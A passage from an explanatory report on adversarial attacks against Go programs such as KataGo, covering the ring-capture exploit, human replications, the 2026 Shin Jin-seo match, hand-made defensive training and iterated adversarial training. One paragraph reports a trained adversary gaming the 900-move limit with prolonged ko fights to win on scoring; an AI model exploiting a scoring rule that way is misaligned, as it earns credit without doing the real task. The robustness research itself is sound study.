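Part of the explanation is that large rings are rare. A commenter in *Go has been un-solved*, another LessWrong discussion, estimated that vulnerable ones probably occur in fewer than 0.1 per cent of normal games. If so, self-play would provide little practice with them. Wu suggested a more specific mechanism. The network passes information about liberties from stone to stone, and on a closed loop it may be unable to detect when the information has come full circle. It would then count the same liberties repeatedly and greatly overestimate the ring's safety. This is still a hypothesis, and experiments with a different type of network are relevant to it.

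To look for signs of the error inside the network, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differ by one or two stones. One position in each pair contains a ring, and the other contains an almost identical group with a gap. In a pair from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone breaks the ring. The change is worth at most one point and does not affect which groups live, how many liberties they have or what the best next moves are. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently.

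At each layer, KataGo's network holds 256 board-sized grids of numbers, called channels. The channels for the two positions were fairly similar in layer 25 of about forty, but in layer 26 two or three of them differed strongly across the entire board. The same channels also differed in a pair of positions constructed by hand and, less strongly, in a pair where the ring was safe. As a control, the researchers moved a stone on a board where the ring was already broken, and these channels showed nothing unusual.

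The researchers also compared the 2022 network with a later one that had trained on ring positions, and the largest differences were again in these channels. Less specific differences began to grow several layers earlier, so the error seen in layer 26 may start elsewhere. The researchers did not alter the channels to see whether KataGo's judgement would improve, so the evidence links the channels to rings but does not show that they cause the mistake.

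### What search can and cannot repair

To see how much search KataGo needed, Pelrine picked ten lost games and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. KataGo had originally played with 1,600 visits, against the older adversary. The team then gave it more:

| Visits | Positions with a correct first choice |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 |
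| 250,000 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 8 |

In the two remaining positions, KataGo with 500,000 visits played a clearly losing move in one and a move that only postponed the decision in the other. Search clearly helps KataGo once such a position has arisen, as well as making it less likely to build a ring. However, the sample is small, and Pelrine chose positions where the right and wrong moves were easy to tell apart.

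The fully trained adversary set deeper traps than the older version. Pelrine compared 25 of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits with 25 of the older version's wins against KataGo at 1,600 visits. The average number of moves between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself rose from 6.4 with the older version to 8.4 with the fully trained one. Longer traps are harder for a search to detect because it has to follow the right line almost to the capture before the value head stops rating the ring as safe.

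Some of KataGo's improvement with search was due to the adversary's mistakes. A-MCTS-S assumes that the victim does not search, so the adversary sometimes delayed a capture because it predicted that KataGo would not defend. The adversary lost nine games against KataGo with a million visits, but had held a winning position in five of them. When the team replayed the adversary's final mistakes in those five games, A-MCTS-R, which simulates the victim's search, found the right move every time. In three of the games, it needed to simulate only 100 of KataGo's million visits. Winning all five would have raised the adversary's win rate from 82 to 92 per cent.

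The researchers took five random games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, went back to the last position in each where it could still have won, and gave it a billion visits for that move. It chose a losing move in all five.

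## Human players and other Go programs

Kellin Pelrine later carried out the ring attack by hand. According to FAR AI, Pelrine prepared by studying records of the adversary's games and played without help from a program. The trained adversary relies on a search that simulates KataGo's replies, and a person has no equivalent. Pelrine's games therefore test whether the attack needs exact knowledge of one network or whether a player can use it against any program with the same weakness.

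### How a person captures a ring

Most of the games were against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo that was then the strongest bot available on the online server KGS. It was ranked 9 dan, the top of the server's scale. Under the normal conditions for human players, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games (93 per cent, with an exact 95 per cent confidence interval of 68 to nearly 100). In the one lost game, Pelrine captured a ring as planned, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

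Pelrine also beat two programs running at 100,000 visits, almost 800 times as many as Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo needs to surpass every human. The programs were Leela Zero and KataGo with a newer network, which FAR AI considers at least as strong as the 2022 one. Pelrine won six of nine further games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

Pelrine starts the attack by building a small group as bait inside an area the program controls. The group has barely enough room to live. The program plays around it to contain it, and the containing stones link up into a ring. The program can reach this stage without blundering. In the game against KataGo, Pelrine had arranged the stones by move 95 so that KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in its ring.

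Pelrine then surrounds the ring from outside. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong with instructions for players, explains that these outer stones don't need eyes of their own and only have to stop the ring from connecting to the program's other stones. Against Leela Zero, Pelrine passed up a safer connecting move to attempt the encirclement. Once the ring was surrounded, Leela Zero could still have saved it by capturing one of the surrounding groups.

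The two sides then race to fill liberties. Counting them may suggest that the attacker cannot win, but the recipe is to continue anyway, because the program usually plays elsewhere. Its moves are often the small, slack ones that programs make when they are far ahead. Some contain a threat that needs an answer, but the attacker can ignore many of them. Eventually the ring cannot be saved, even though it still has several liberties. In one game against the KGS bot, this happened at move 189, and the bot resigned at move 237, after the capture.

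Throughout, Pelrine has to keep enough territory elsewhere for the capture to decide the game. These are the approximate move numbers in four of the wins:

| Stage | KataGo, 100,000 visits | Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | KGS bot, even game | KGS bot with nine extra stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner group in place | 36 | 61 | 41 | 38 |
| Ring surrounded | 122 | 156 | 133 | 141 |
| Program resigns | 210 | 199 | 237 | 227 |

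The last column is from a game in which Pelrine gave the bot a nine-stone handicap. Pelrine also won after giving it three and five stones. Black's extra stones surrounded the inner group from the start, which made that group harder to set up. At move 141 Pelrine's encirclement was full of holes, and the bot could easily have made its stones safe or captured important white ones, but it did neither. A human professional with nine extra stones would win practically every game against any opponent, so it is very hard to explain this result by Pelrine being a little stronger, or the bot a little weaker, than their ranks suggest.

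A person still needs skill to carry out the attack. The LessWrong post estimates that Pelrine was a 6-dan amateur when active in tournaments, roughly comparable to an international master in chess and well below a professional. It warns readers that they probably could not do the same. The trained adversary can win while playing at a novice level because its search predicts KataGo's replies. A person lacks that search and has to compensate by reading out fights and keeping groups connected.

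Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games correspond to an Elo lead of about 460 points over the bot. No single rating fits both that lead and Pelrine's results against people. A top professional would be a clear favourite against Pelrine, and the bot would be a clear favourite against the professional, yet Pelrine beat the bot in almost every game. The trained adversary revealed the same kind of cycle, but Pelrine, unlike the adversary, is a competent player.

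### Zero-shot transfer

Wang and colleagues also ran the original cyclic adversary, without further training, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Both programs used their final networks, Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF with 80,000. At these settings both won most of their games against the 2022 KataGo network with 128 visits, so the researchers expected them to be superhuman too. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent; exact 95 per cent interval about 3 to 12 per cent) and 5 of 142 against ELF (3.5 per cent; interval about 1 to 8 per cent).

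These rates are far below the 97 per cent against KataGo, but they should be judged against what a player of the adversary's strength would normally achieve. By the Elo formula, a 3.5 per cent win rate corresponds to a gap of about 580 points, and even 1.1 per cent, the bottom of the interval, corresponds to less than 800. One commenter on the LessWrong post took the low rates as a sign that the problem was peculiar to KataGo. In the same discussion, a member of the research team calculated that someone who won 3.5 per cent of games against the best human would rank among the world's top 250, and ELF is probably stronger than the best human.

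The adversary, ranked about 17 kyu, is far below that level. GnuGo, a program of modest amateur strength, is 2,068 points below Lee Sedol in Wang and colleagues' calculations, so the formula would give it one win in roughly 150,000 games against him. An ordinary 17-kyu player should do even worse. The researcher added that the adversary's wins against Leela Zero and ELF came from capturing rings, which rules out an unrelated fault as the cause. The commenter then withdrew the objection.

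The low rates may have more to do with the adversary than with how secure the other programs are. During these games its search still predicted KataGo's moves, so Leela Zero and ELF repeatedly played moves it had not predicted. The researchers did not correct this because it would have required a lot of extra programming and they were not sure it would help. David Wu, KataGo's creator, gave another reason in the discussion. Programs favour different moves, and the adversary had learned to use KataGo's preferences to steer the game towards a ring. Wu expected an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF to win consistently.

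Pelrine's six wins in nine games against Leela Zero support this view. The comparison is loose because Leela Zero had about a tenth as many visits in those games, and nine games is a small sample. Still, a person who understands the aim can adapt the moves to a new opponent, and a strong player does not need to give up most of the board to build the trap.

Wang and colleagues list other people who have since independently reproduced the attack against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, and FineArt, a strong Chinese program. According to the researcher on LessWrong, a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili also appeared to have beaten several versions of KataGo after giving them nine stones. These reports show that the attack works against many programs, but not how often it works, because they don't include counts of wins and losses as Pelrine's games do.

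### A shared shortcut

Wu ran Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo (another independent reimplementation of AlphaZero) on test positions and found that all three badly misjudged rings, as KataGo did. The Bilibili user's positions produced similar errors in FineArt and in Golaxy, another Chinese program. Different teams trained these programs, so the cause is probably something in their common design rather than an accident of one training run.

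Wu's hypothesis that the network counts a ring's liberties repeatedly offers such a cause. Adding up liberties from stone to stone is the easiest method for a convolutional network to learn, and it gives the right total on a chain with two ends. On the small ring in the previous section, which has two liberties, the running count would reach two after one lap, four after two, and six after three. The correct method requires keeping track of which points have already been counted, which is harder to learn and almost never matters in normal games. Networks trained separately could easily learn the same shortcut.

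The LessWrong poster doubted that this explanation was complete, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group's liberties lie inside it. Wu replied that this supports the hypothesis, since the errors appear only when there is a large ring. Wu had also edited positions so that the surrounding stones no longer formed a closed loop but the inner group still could not escape. KataGo's errors disappeared, so the surrounded inner group itself is unlikely to be their cause. Wu gave the general explanation a more than 70 per cent chance of being right. None of these tests can separate the effect of convolution from that of self-play, because all the programs use both. Later experiments with transformers address that question.

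### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in an official match in Seoul. The handicap and time limits favoured Shin. Efimenko (2026), in *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, a course on the match, explains that they were meant to give both sides roughly equal chances, because people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms.

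Shin played Black and received two stones in every game. Lantz's *go lives* (2026) describes this as a slight advantage, worth about one extra move at the start. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, puts its value at around 17 points. Shin had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

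Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). An unexpected early move by KataGo had put him in trouble, according to *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026).

In the second game Shin chose a long, complicated opening sequence called Mi Yuting's flying dagger. According to 羊城晚报, he wanted to settle a large part of the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo recovered ground in the middle of the game, and Shin said afterwards that at one point he thought he was losing. He won by 4.5 points after almost five hours.

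Shin started the third game with a lead of 18.5 points and an estimated 99 per cent chance of winning, according to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). KataGo changed its opening, both sides concentrated on territory without fierce fighting, and Shin won by 11.5 points in 221 moves. The 99 per cent estimate presumably assumes that both sides play at the program's level, since Shin had just lost one of two games with the same handicap.

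The accounts of the match contain no sign of a ring attack. Capturing a ring normally swings the score by far more than the margins here, and it requires a long fight around unsettled groups, which Shin tried to avoid. According to 羊城晚报, the reason for this caution is that when a program leaves an unsettled group alone, a human opponent can be almost certain that it has a good reply ready. The ring attack works because this assumption is false for rings.

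The second game opened with the flying dagger, which used to be a known weak point of Go programs. The member of the research team who commented on LessWrong in 2023 listed it alongside ladders, long sequences in which one side chases a group across the board. He added that developers had since introduced countermeasures and that neither could consistently beat a program like KataGo. Shin's own account suggests that he had a purpose other than exploiting this weakness. He described his opening plan as successful, but his final lead was smaller than the handicap, so there is little evidence that KataGo made a serious mistake in the opening.

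KataGo made up part of the handicap in both of Shin's wins. From a starting deficit of 18.5 points, it recovered 14 points in the second game and 7 in the third. A player who is ahead gives up points for safety, so these figures don't show how much Shin would have lost by in even games. But the results are consistent with KataGo still being stronger than the best human in ordinary play, by a margin that two stones and a large time advantage can overcome.

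Pelrine, a much weaker player than Shin, had beaten KataGo without a handicap years before Shin did, and had beaten a KataGo bot after giving it nine stones. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* nevertheless presented Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) more carefully called the second game the first win over KataGo in an official game, though with two stones.

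### Ke Jie's remarks

A month after Shin's match, Ke Jie said on a livestream that people could beat the best programs by playing badly on purpose. Ke is an eight-time world champion who lost 0–3 to AlphaGo in 2017. His words were "装弱智就能赢", roughly "pretend to be an idiot and you can win", though the Chinese is cruder. The remarks appear in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), which a media account uploaded to the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

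According to the article, Ke said that people who study how to beat Go programs had set a very weak program against a strong one and then found that humans could do the same. The human plays chaotic moves, and the program follows along and gradually loses its advantage, even with a nine-stone handicap. Ke called the weakness a bug and said that such wins do not come from real strength. The weak program, the human imitators and the nine stones all match the ring attack, so Ke was almost certainly describing the research from 2022 and 2023, although the article opens by presenting the method as one he had discovered for beating AlphaGo.

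The remarks are misleading as instructions. None of Wang and colleagues' hand-written programs, including one that mirrors the opponent's moves, did well once the 2022 KataGo network had even four visits. Pelrine's moves follow a precise plan, though they may look foolish to someone who believes the ring is safe.

Ke also said that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo in 2017 had he known about the bug. This is plausible, because AlphaGo was also a convolutional program and every such program examined has misjudged rings. Nobody has tested AlphaGo for the bug, however, and "certainly" is too strong even for a player of Ke's ability, since Pelrine lost three of nine games against Leela Zero. Whether Ke is right that people can now more or less beat the best current programs depends on how well later training has repaired the weakness.

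### Whether such programs are superhuman

The LessWrong post originally said that Go had been "unsolved". Readers objected that a solved game is one whose result under perfect play is known, which was never true of Go on a full-size board. The author dropped the word but still argued that there are probably no superhuman Go programs, because strong human players can reliably beat the best ones.

Critics replied that the credit belonged to a computer, because a program trained much like KataGo had discovered the strategy using considerable computing power and people merely carried it out. The author compared this to preparation in chess, where a player who studies Magnus Carlsen's games with a computer, finds a refutation of a favourite opening and wins with it has still beaten Carlsen. One critic answered that a player who could query a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times would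 be a borderline case. The author replied that nobody can memorise millions of variations, so the computer has to supply something short enough to learn and general enough to use in many positions, which would count as a strategy among human players.

The author is right that Pelrine won the games himself, since he had to recognise when the idea applied and make it work over about two hundred moves without help. But the origin of the idea matters when judging how likely people were to find the weakness on their own. KataGo had been public for more than three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before their adversary did.

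The author also conceded that Carlsen probably has no flaw that a generally weak player could exploit as the adversary exploits KataGo. This difference between KataGo and a human champion matters more than the source of the strategy. Strong human players also lose to prepared opponents, but they don't lose to novices or when they start with a nine-stone advantage.

Distinguishing average from worst-case strength resolves much of the disagreement. Suppose a program wins 99 per cent of its games against ordinary opponents and 7 per cent against people who know the ring attack, which is about the share that the KGS bot won against Pelrine. If one opponent in a hundred knows the attack, the program wins 98 per cent of its games overall, and its rating barely changes. If half of them know it, the figure drops to 53 per cent. The program is identical in both cases, so a high rating can be accurate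 for the opponents it has met without predicting how it will do against the next one. Researchers call a program superhuman when its estimated rating is above that of the best human. The programs that Pelrine beat met this definition, which does not require that no human can beat them.

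## KataGo's training on hand-made attack positions

Wu began to repair the ring weakness in mid-December 2022, within weeks of the first successful ring attack. The repair changed only the starting positions of some training games, not KataGo's network design or search. KataGo's training already used this method for other weaknesses, and Wu had fixed KataGo's mistakes in the flying dagger opening this way. About 14 per cent of KataGo's self-play games start from custom positions that ordinary self-play rarely reaches.

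Wu picked the ring positions by hand from the original cyclic adversary's games. In a message that Wang and colleagues quote, Wu describes spending hours on contrasting versions of them, in which the same group has different numbers of liberties or of eyes that only look false. A false eye is a hole whose surrounding stones are not all connected, so the opponent can threaten some of them and force the owner to fill it. In a ring-shaped group, those stones may be connected around the other side of the ring, which makes the eye real. The contrasts presumably matter because a network trained only on doomed rings could learn to treat every ring as doomed.

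### Why so few positions, and why they work

Vulnerable rings are rare in ordinary self-play. In a forum post that luigi quotes in *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu pointed out that many of the rings KataGo misjudges are safe anyway, so the mistake often does no harm. Professional games contain too few rings to make up for this shortage, but the adversary's games supplied plenty.

A game that starts from a hand-made attack position skips the hundred or more moves an adversary needs to build a ring, and it needs no adversary because KataGo plays both sides. If one side captures the ring, training on the result and on who owned each point corrects the network's estimate for that shape. luigi suggested training on a toroidal board, where opposite edges join, as another source of rings.

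At first only about 0.08 per cent of self-play games started from ring positions, and Wu was not sure that this would have any effect. According to Wang and colleagues, the aim was to teach KataGo about rings while preserving its strength in normal games, which most of its users care about. Wu added more positions as players online found other kinds of ring, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent. KataGo's networks kept getting stronger, but they also had more training and a new design, so this doesn't prove that the ring positions didn't weaken them.

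### The May 2023 network

The last network before the change lost all 50 of its test games against the original cyclic adversary at 200 visits. Over the next five months the adversary's win rate fell steadily, and it did about as follows against a network from May 2023:

| KataGo's visits | Adversary's wins | Upper end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 118 of 2,000 (5.9%) | 7.0% |
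| 32 | 0 of 50 | 7.1% |
| 1,600 | 0 of 400 | 0.9% |

The adversary's 50 straight losses at 32 visits are weaker evidence than they seem that the defence had stopped this particular adversary. With a true win rate of 7 per cent, the rate it achieved against no search, it would lose 50 games in a row about once in 37 attempts, since $0.93^{50} \approx 0.027$. The result is therefore just about compatible with that rate. The 400 games at 1,600 visits are much better evidence.

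Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary by continuing its training, this time against defended networks. They started with an earlier defended network at 32 visits and worked up to the May 2023 network at 2,048. After another 1,155 V100 GPU-days, the adversary won 188 of 400 games (47 per cent) against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. It also won 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on FAR AI's website. That is 17.5 per cent, with an exact 95 per cent interval of about 7 to 33.

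The adversary still won by capturing rings, but it now built them in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. Its win rate against the undefended 2022 network fell from 97 to 56 per cent at 4,096 visits, so the defence had changed which rings KataGo misjudged as well as how many.

The researchers stopped because of a conference deadline, while the win rate was still rising. They guessed from the shape of the curve that reaching a 90 per cent win rate would take about 10,000 GPU-days, and they thought it plausible that with much more training on ring positions, KataGo could take too much compute to exploit. KataGo's later networks made it possible to test this idea. Tseng and colleagues estimated that the December 2023 network had received 3.3 times as much of this training as the May 2023 network, and the May 2024 network 4.7 times as much.

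### The December 2023 network

To attack the December network, Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned the May 2023 adversary for another 1,098 GPU-days. They called the result continuous-adversary because they switched to newer KataGo networks as these came out between August and December. It won 65 per cent of games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27 per cent at 65,536, although it had hardly ever trained against more than 512 visits.

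*Positional adversarial training*, on FAR AI's website, describes one of the adversary's wins at 65,536 visits. The adversary outlined a large group in the centre by move 65, and KataGo had loosely encircled it by move 98. KataGo's last chance to save its ring was at move 210, and the adversary captured the ring at move 217.

This adversary nearly always builds the same pattern of stones inside the ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the defence blocked many variants of the attack and left only a narrow set that worked. They had also trained another adversary against a different defended network, in an experiment with a live opponent. Without any training against the December network, that adversary still won 36 per cent of games against it at 4,096 visits.

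Pelrine found this version much harder to copy by hand than the original. More than 20 attempts failed at 512 visits. In the successful game, Pelrine arranged for the last threat against the ring to also cut off a tail of stones attached to it, which gave the move another natural purpose. KataGo gave up the tail, a large loss, but was still well ahead as long as the ring survived. It could have saved the ring by capturing part of the inner group, but it played elsewhere. KataGo made the same mistake in that position with 4,096 visits.

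### The gift attack

Both of these adversaries descended from one that already built rings. To look for a different weakness, Tseng and colleagues started another from an early checkpoint of the original adversary, before it had learned to build rings. They trained it against the December network for 1,697 GPU-days. Without building rings, it won 91 per cent of games against that network playing at 512 visits, though the network surpasses every human at 64.

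The trick depends on a pattern called "sending two, returning one". In this example, the adversary is Black (X), KataGo is White (O), and White's outer stones are safe. It is White's turn.

```
3   O O O O O .
2   X X X X O .
1   . X . O . O
    A B C D E F
```

Black's five stones have only one eye, at A1, and are dead. White can connect at E1 whenever Black threatens anything, and can then capture the group by playing C1 and A1. The attack succeeds if White does this instead:

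1. White plays C1. This is the gift. The stones at C1 and D1 now form a pair with one liberty, E1.
2. Black plays E1 and captures both.
3. White would like to play D1, which would capture the stone at E1. But the board would then look exactly as it did before step 1, and positional superko forbids that.
4. White plays elsewhere, and Black plays D1. Black now has eyes at A1 and C1, and White can never capture the group.

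White's only way out is to make a threat in step 4 that Black must answer. This changes the board, so the recapture at D1 becomes legal. The adversary therefore needs a position where White has few such threats. Situational superko would allow the recapture immediately, because it was White's turn in the earlier position and would now be Black's. White would still only return to the starting position, so the gift makes no sense under either rule.

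The network's superko input does not prevent the mistake because it covers only the position being evaluated, and the forbidden recapture is still two moves away at the time of the gift.

One published game shows how the adversary uses the pattern. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 per cent. The adversary made small incursions into KataGo's territory, where correct play would eventually have captured the invading stones. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, when doing so was still harmless, and kept offering them. At move 263 the adversary formed an eye at the top, after which any further offer there would save the whole group. KataGo offered the stones again at move 344, the adversary captured them at move 345, and two moves later the group was alive. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5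 points.

The adversary used 600 visits in these tests and KataGo used 512, but the adversary did not need this extra search to win. It still won more than half its games with only 64 visits, and at least 13 per cent with no search.

More search by KataGo stops the attack, and the adversary's win rate drops sharply beyond about 1,024 visits. Pelrine succeeded against the December network without search, but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. According to Pelrine, the attack works only if KataGo rates the gift highly enough to play it but doesn't search that part of the board closely enough to find the reply. The gift is also easier for search to detect than a ring attack, because the damage follows within a few moves, whereas the decisive mistake in a ring attack can come long before the capture.

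The attack is very specialised and won no games against the 2022 network, even at 4 visits. But Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions, so probably the error is old and the adversary had only learned to steer one network into it.

During training, the adversary also learned to win against KataGo by exploiting the 900-move limit. It used ko fights to prolong games until they reached the limit, when the training software scored the unfinished board. At one stage, 59 per cent of games ended this way. Tseng and colleagues first counted such games as losses, then penalised them more than any ordinary loss, and the behaviour disappeared.

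### The May 2024 network

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both of these adversaries to KataGo's training. This took effect faster than the first time. By the May 2024 network, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent, and the gift adversary lost all 200 games at 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned the May 2023 adversary against the new network for 293 GPU-days. It then won 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536, and its win rate was still rising when they stopped training to save compute. They called it big-adversary because it makes KataGo build a larger, oblong ring. It also connects the stones around the ring so that they have more liberties, which may force KataGo to look further ahead to see the danger in time.

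The big adversary also won 35 per cent of games against the older December network at 65,536 visits. The continuous adversary won 27 per cent, although it had trained specifically against that network and for almost four times as long. People find the big adversary easier to copy. In July 2024 Pelrine used the larger ring to beat the December network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

None of these networks meets the human standard of robustness. Tseng and colleagues note that an amateur could defeat the ring attacks by capturing the stones inside the ring in time, and the gift attack by not offering the gift.

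The paper's introduction gives a higher figure for a ring attack than any of these. Tseng and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised the original adversary's win rate against the defended program from 0 to 92 per cent, using 8 per cent as much compute as the defence. They don't name the network or the number of visits there, but the compute figure suggests which network they mean. Getting from the original adversary to the big one took 3,671 − 2,223 = 1,448 GPU-days. That is 7.9 per cent of the 41,511 − 23,099 = 18,412 GPU-days that KataGo's training took from the last undefended network to May 2024. The same calculation for the December network gives 22 per cent. The 92 per cent therefore probably refers to the May 2024 network with well under 4,096 visits, since the adversary won only 75 per cent at that number. It is not comparable with the 97 per cent that the original adversary achieved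 against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits.

### What attack and defence cost

The three ring attacks compare as follows. The second and third started from the adversary in the first row.

| KataGo network | Its training, GPU-days | Further training of the adversary, GPU-days | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 25,888 | 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
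| December 2023 | 33,482 | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 41,511 | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

Counting everything from random weights onwards, the adversaries used 13, 13 and 9 per cent as much compute as their victims. The original adversary's share was 10 per cent on the same basis. (Wang and colleagues' figure of 14 per cent rests on a lower estimate for the 2022 network, which left out the deeper searches in KataGo's volunteer-run training.)

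The table shows no rise in the amount of training needed for a new attack, as we would expect if training on ring positions were making KataGo steadily harder to exploit. This is rough evidence, because luck plays a large part in this kind of training. Tseng and colleagues guess that the continuous adversary was slow because its series of opponents was too long and it had settled on a ring that was hard to improve. They do not think the December network was harder to beat. The defence did help somewhat, since all three adversaries did worse at 4,096 visits than the original had done against the undefended network.

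Extra search helped the May 2024 network very little. The big adversary's lead shrank by about 150 Elo points between 4,096 and 65,536 visits, or about 37 points per doubling. The undefended network gained a similar amount against the original adversary, about 40 points per doubling. The December network gained about 70 points per doubling against the continuous adversary.

The 8 per cent figure in the paper's introduction counts all of KataGo's training after December 2022 as defence, though nearly all of it was ordinary self-play. If between 0.08 and 0.3 per cent of the games started from ring positions, and these games took as much compute as any others, they used roughly 15 to 55 GPU-days by May 2024. The four attacks on defended networks, including the gift attack, used about 4,200. Once Wu had examples of an attack, teaching KataGo to withstand it therefore took very little compute,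 though it also took hours of work by hand. But Wu could only add positions after someone had found the attack, and each time the researchers returned with a new adversary, it won again.

### Networks released since

In May 2024 KataGo also began releasing larger and stronger convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues did not attack them, because they would have had to adapt their software to a newer version of KataGo. No published study appears to have trained a new adversary against these networks or against any KataGo network released in 2025 or 2026, including the 2026 transformer networks.

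Running the old adversaries against the new networks would not show whether the new networks are robust. The continuous adversary won only 3 per cent of its games against the May 2024 network, but that network then lost most of its games to an adversary that had needed only 293 GPU-days of further training. Ke Jie's claim that people can still beat the best programs is also untested for the new networks. Pelrine's win in July 2024 supports it only for a network that was already seven months old.

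## Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also tested iterated adversarial training, a defence that needs no hand-picked positions. It alternates between training an adversary and training the victim to withstand it, in the hope that workable attacks eventually run out. The victim learns from live games against the adversary, which takes more games than training on hand-picked positions but requires no knowledge of Go.

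### The training loop

Write $v_n$ for the victim and $a_n$ for the adversary after round $n$. The 2022 KataGo network is $v_0$, and the original cyclic adversary is $a_0$. Each round has two steps:

1. Fine-tune $v_{n-1}$ to produce $v_n$. The victim plays 18 per cent of its training games against a frozen copy of $a_{n-1}$ and the rest against itself. Stop when its win rate against the adversary levels off.
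2. Freeze $v_n$ and fine-tune $a_{n-1}$ against it by victim-play to produce $a_n$. Stop when the adversary wins most games at a chosen number of visits, or when the round's compute budget runs out.

The researchers ran nine rounds. No victim trained against $a_9$, which served only to test $v_9$.

The stopping rules left much to judgement. The researchers picked each victim's final checkpoint by hand, preferring a high win rate that also held at neighbouring checkpoints. The number of visits an adversary had to overcome changed from round to round.

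The figure of 18 per cent came from trial runs. When self-play made up 80 per cent of the training data or less, the victim often became much weaker at ordinary Go, and at 95 per cent or more it learned the defence slowly. The researchers therefore aimed for 90 per cent. A self-play game yields training data for the policy head from both sides, while a game against the adversary yields it from only one, so if 82 per cent of games are self-play, they supply $0.82 \times 2 / (0.82 \times 2 + 0.18) \approx 90$ per cent of the data.

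The training for $v_9$ devoted many more games to attacks than KataGo's own training does, and this made the network slightly weaker. At 4,096 visits, its estimated rating is 5,017, which is 107 points below the network it started from but still more than 1,100 above the highest human rating.

### Victims against adversaries

The results for a typical victim $v_n$ depend on which adversary it meets and how much it searches:

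| Victim's visits | Against adversaries from earlier rounds | Against $a_n$, trained to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Still vulnerable | Usually loses |
| 16 | Usually wins | Usually loses |
| 256 | Usually wins, over 95% against $a_{n-1}$ | Varies between rounds |

Later victims withstood attacks that had worked on earlier ones, probably because their training window was large enough to keep the games from every earlier round. The adversaries' older games did drop out of their training window, yet each adversary that could beat its own victim could also beat the earlier ones, and the researchers found no attack that worked only on a later victim. The loop therefore did not cycle as simple self-play does in rock-paper-scissors.

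The victims rarely won every game, even against an adversary they had trained against. In the first round, the win rate levelled off after 14 GPU-days of training, and the researchers continued to 61 in an unsuccessful attempt to reach 100 per cent. In the ninth, the victim won about 97 per cent of games against $a_8$ at 300 visits but only 74 per cent at 8 visits. The network still misjudged some positions in these games, and the additional search compensated for its errors.

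The final adversary, $a_9$, won 59 per cent of games against $v_9$ at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536, although it had never trained against more than 512. *Iterated adversarial training*, on FAR AI's website, describes one game at 65,536 visits in which the adversary completed a diamond of four stones in the centre at move 39. By move 80 the victim had closed a ring around the diamond. The adversary then slowly surrounded the ring. By move 193 the victim could no longer save it, and the adversary captured it at move 231.

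The adversary won 42 per cent of its games against $v_9$, fewer than the half that a copy of $v_9$ would win. But it won by capturing rings that an amateur could have saved, and extra search did little to stop it. Increasing $v_9$'s search from 4,096 to 65,536 visits lowered the adversary's result by about 120 Elo points, or 30 per doubling. The undefended network had gained about 40 per doubling against the original adversary.

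Tseng and colleagues report in the introduction to the published paper that this adversary wins 90 per cent of the time, but they do not give the number of visits. It must be well below 4,096, where the adversary won only 59 per cent of the time. It is most likely 512, because that was the highest number of visits $a_9$ trained against and the next sentence of the introduction compares the result with an 81 per cent win rate measured at 512.

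The adversary's training took 26 per cent as much compute as the victim's. Both totals include all training from random initial weights, and the victim's total of 28,296 GPU-days also includes the compute used to train every adversary it trained against. Counting only the victim's own training would raise the figure to about a third. The last round of attack took 1,005 GPU-days, under 4 per cent of the victim's total, but it started from $a_8$, which an outside attacker would not normally have.

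### Attackers from outside the loop

This head start makes $a_9$ an unrealistic test. It descends from adversaries trained against every intermediate victim, while someone attacking a released program would see only the finished version. It is also closely related to the adversaries that the defence had trained on, so it provides little evidence about unrelated attacks.

Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new adversary against $v_9$ alone, starting from the same early checkpoint as the gift adversary. That checkpoint did not yet build rings, and an outsider could have trained one like it against the public 2022 network. The new adversary learned to build rings anyway. The researchers called it atari-adversary because it leaves many of its own stones in atari.

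Its rings contain a shape called a bamboo joint, two pairs of stones with a gap between them:

```
2   O . O
1   O . O
    A B C
```

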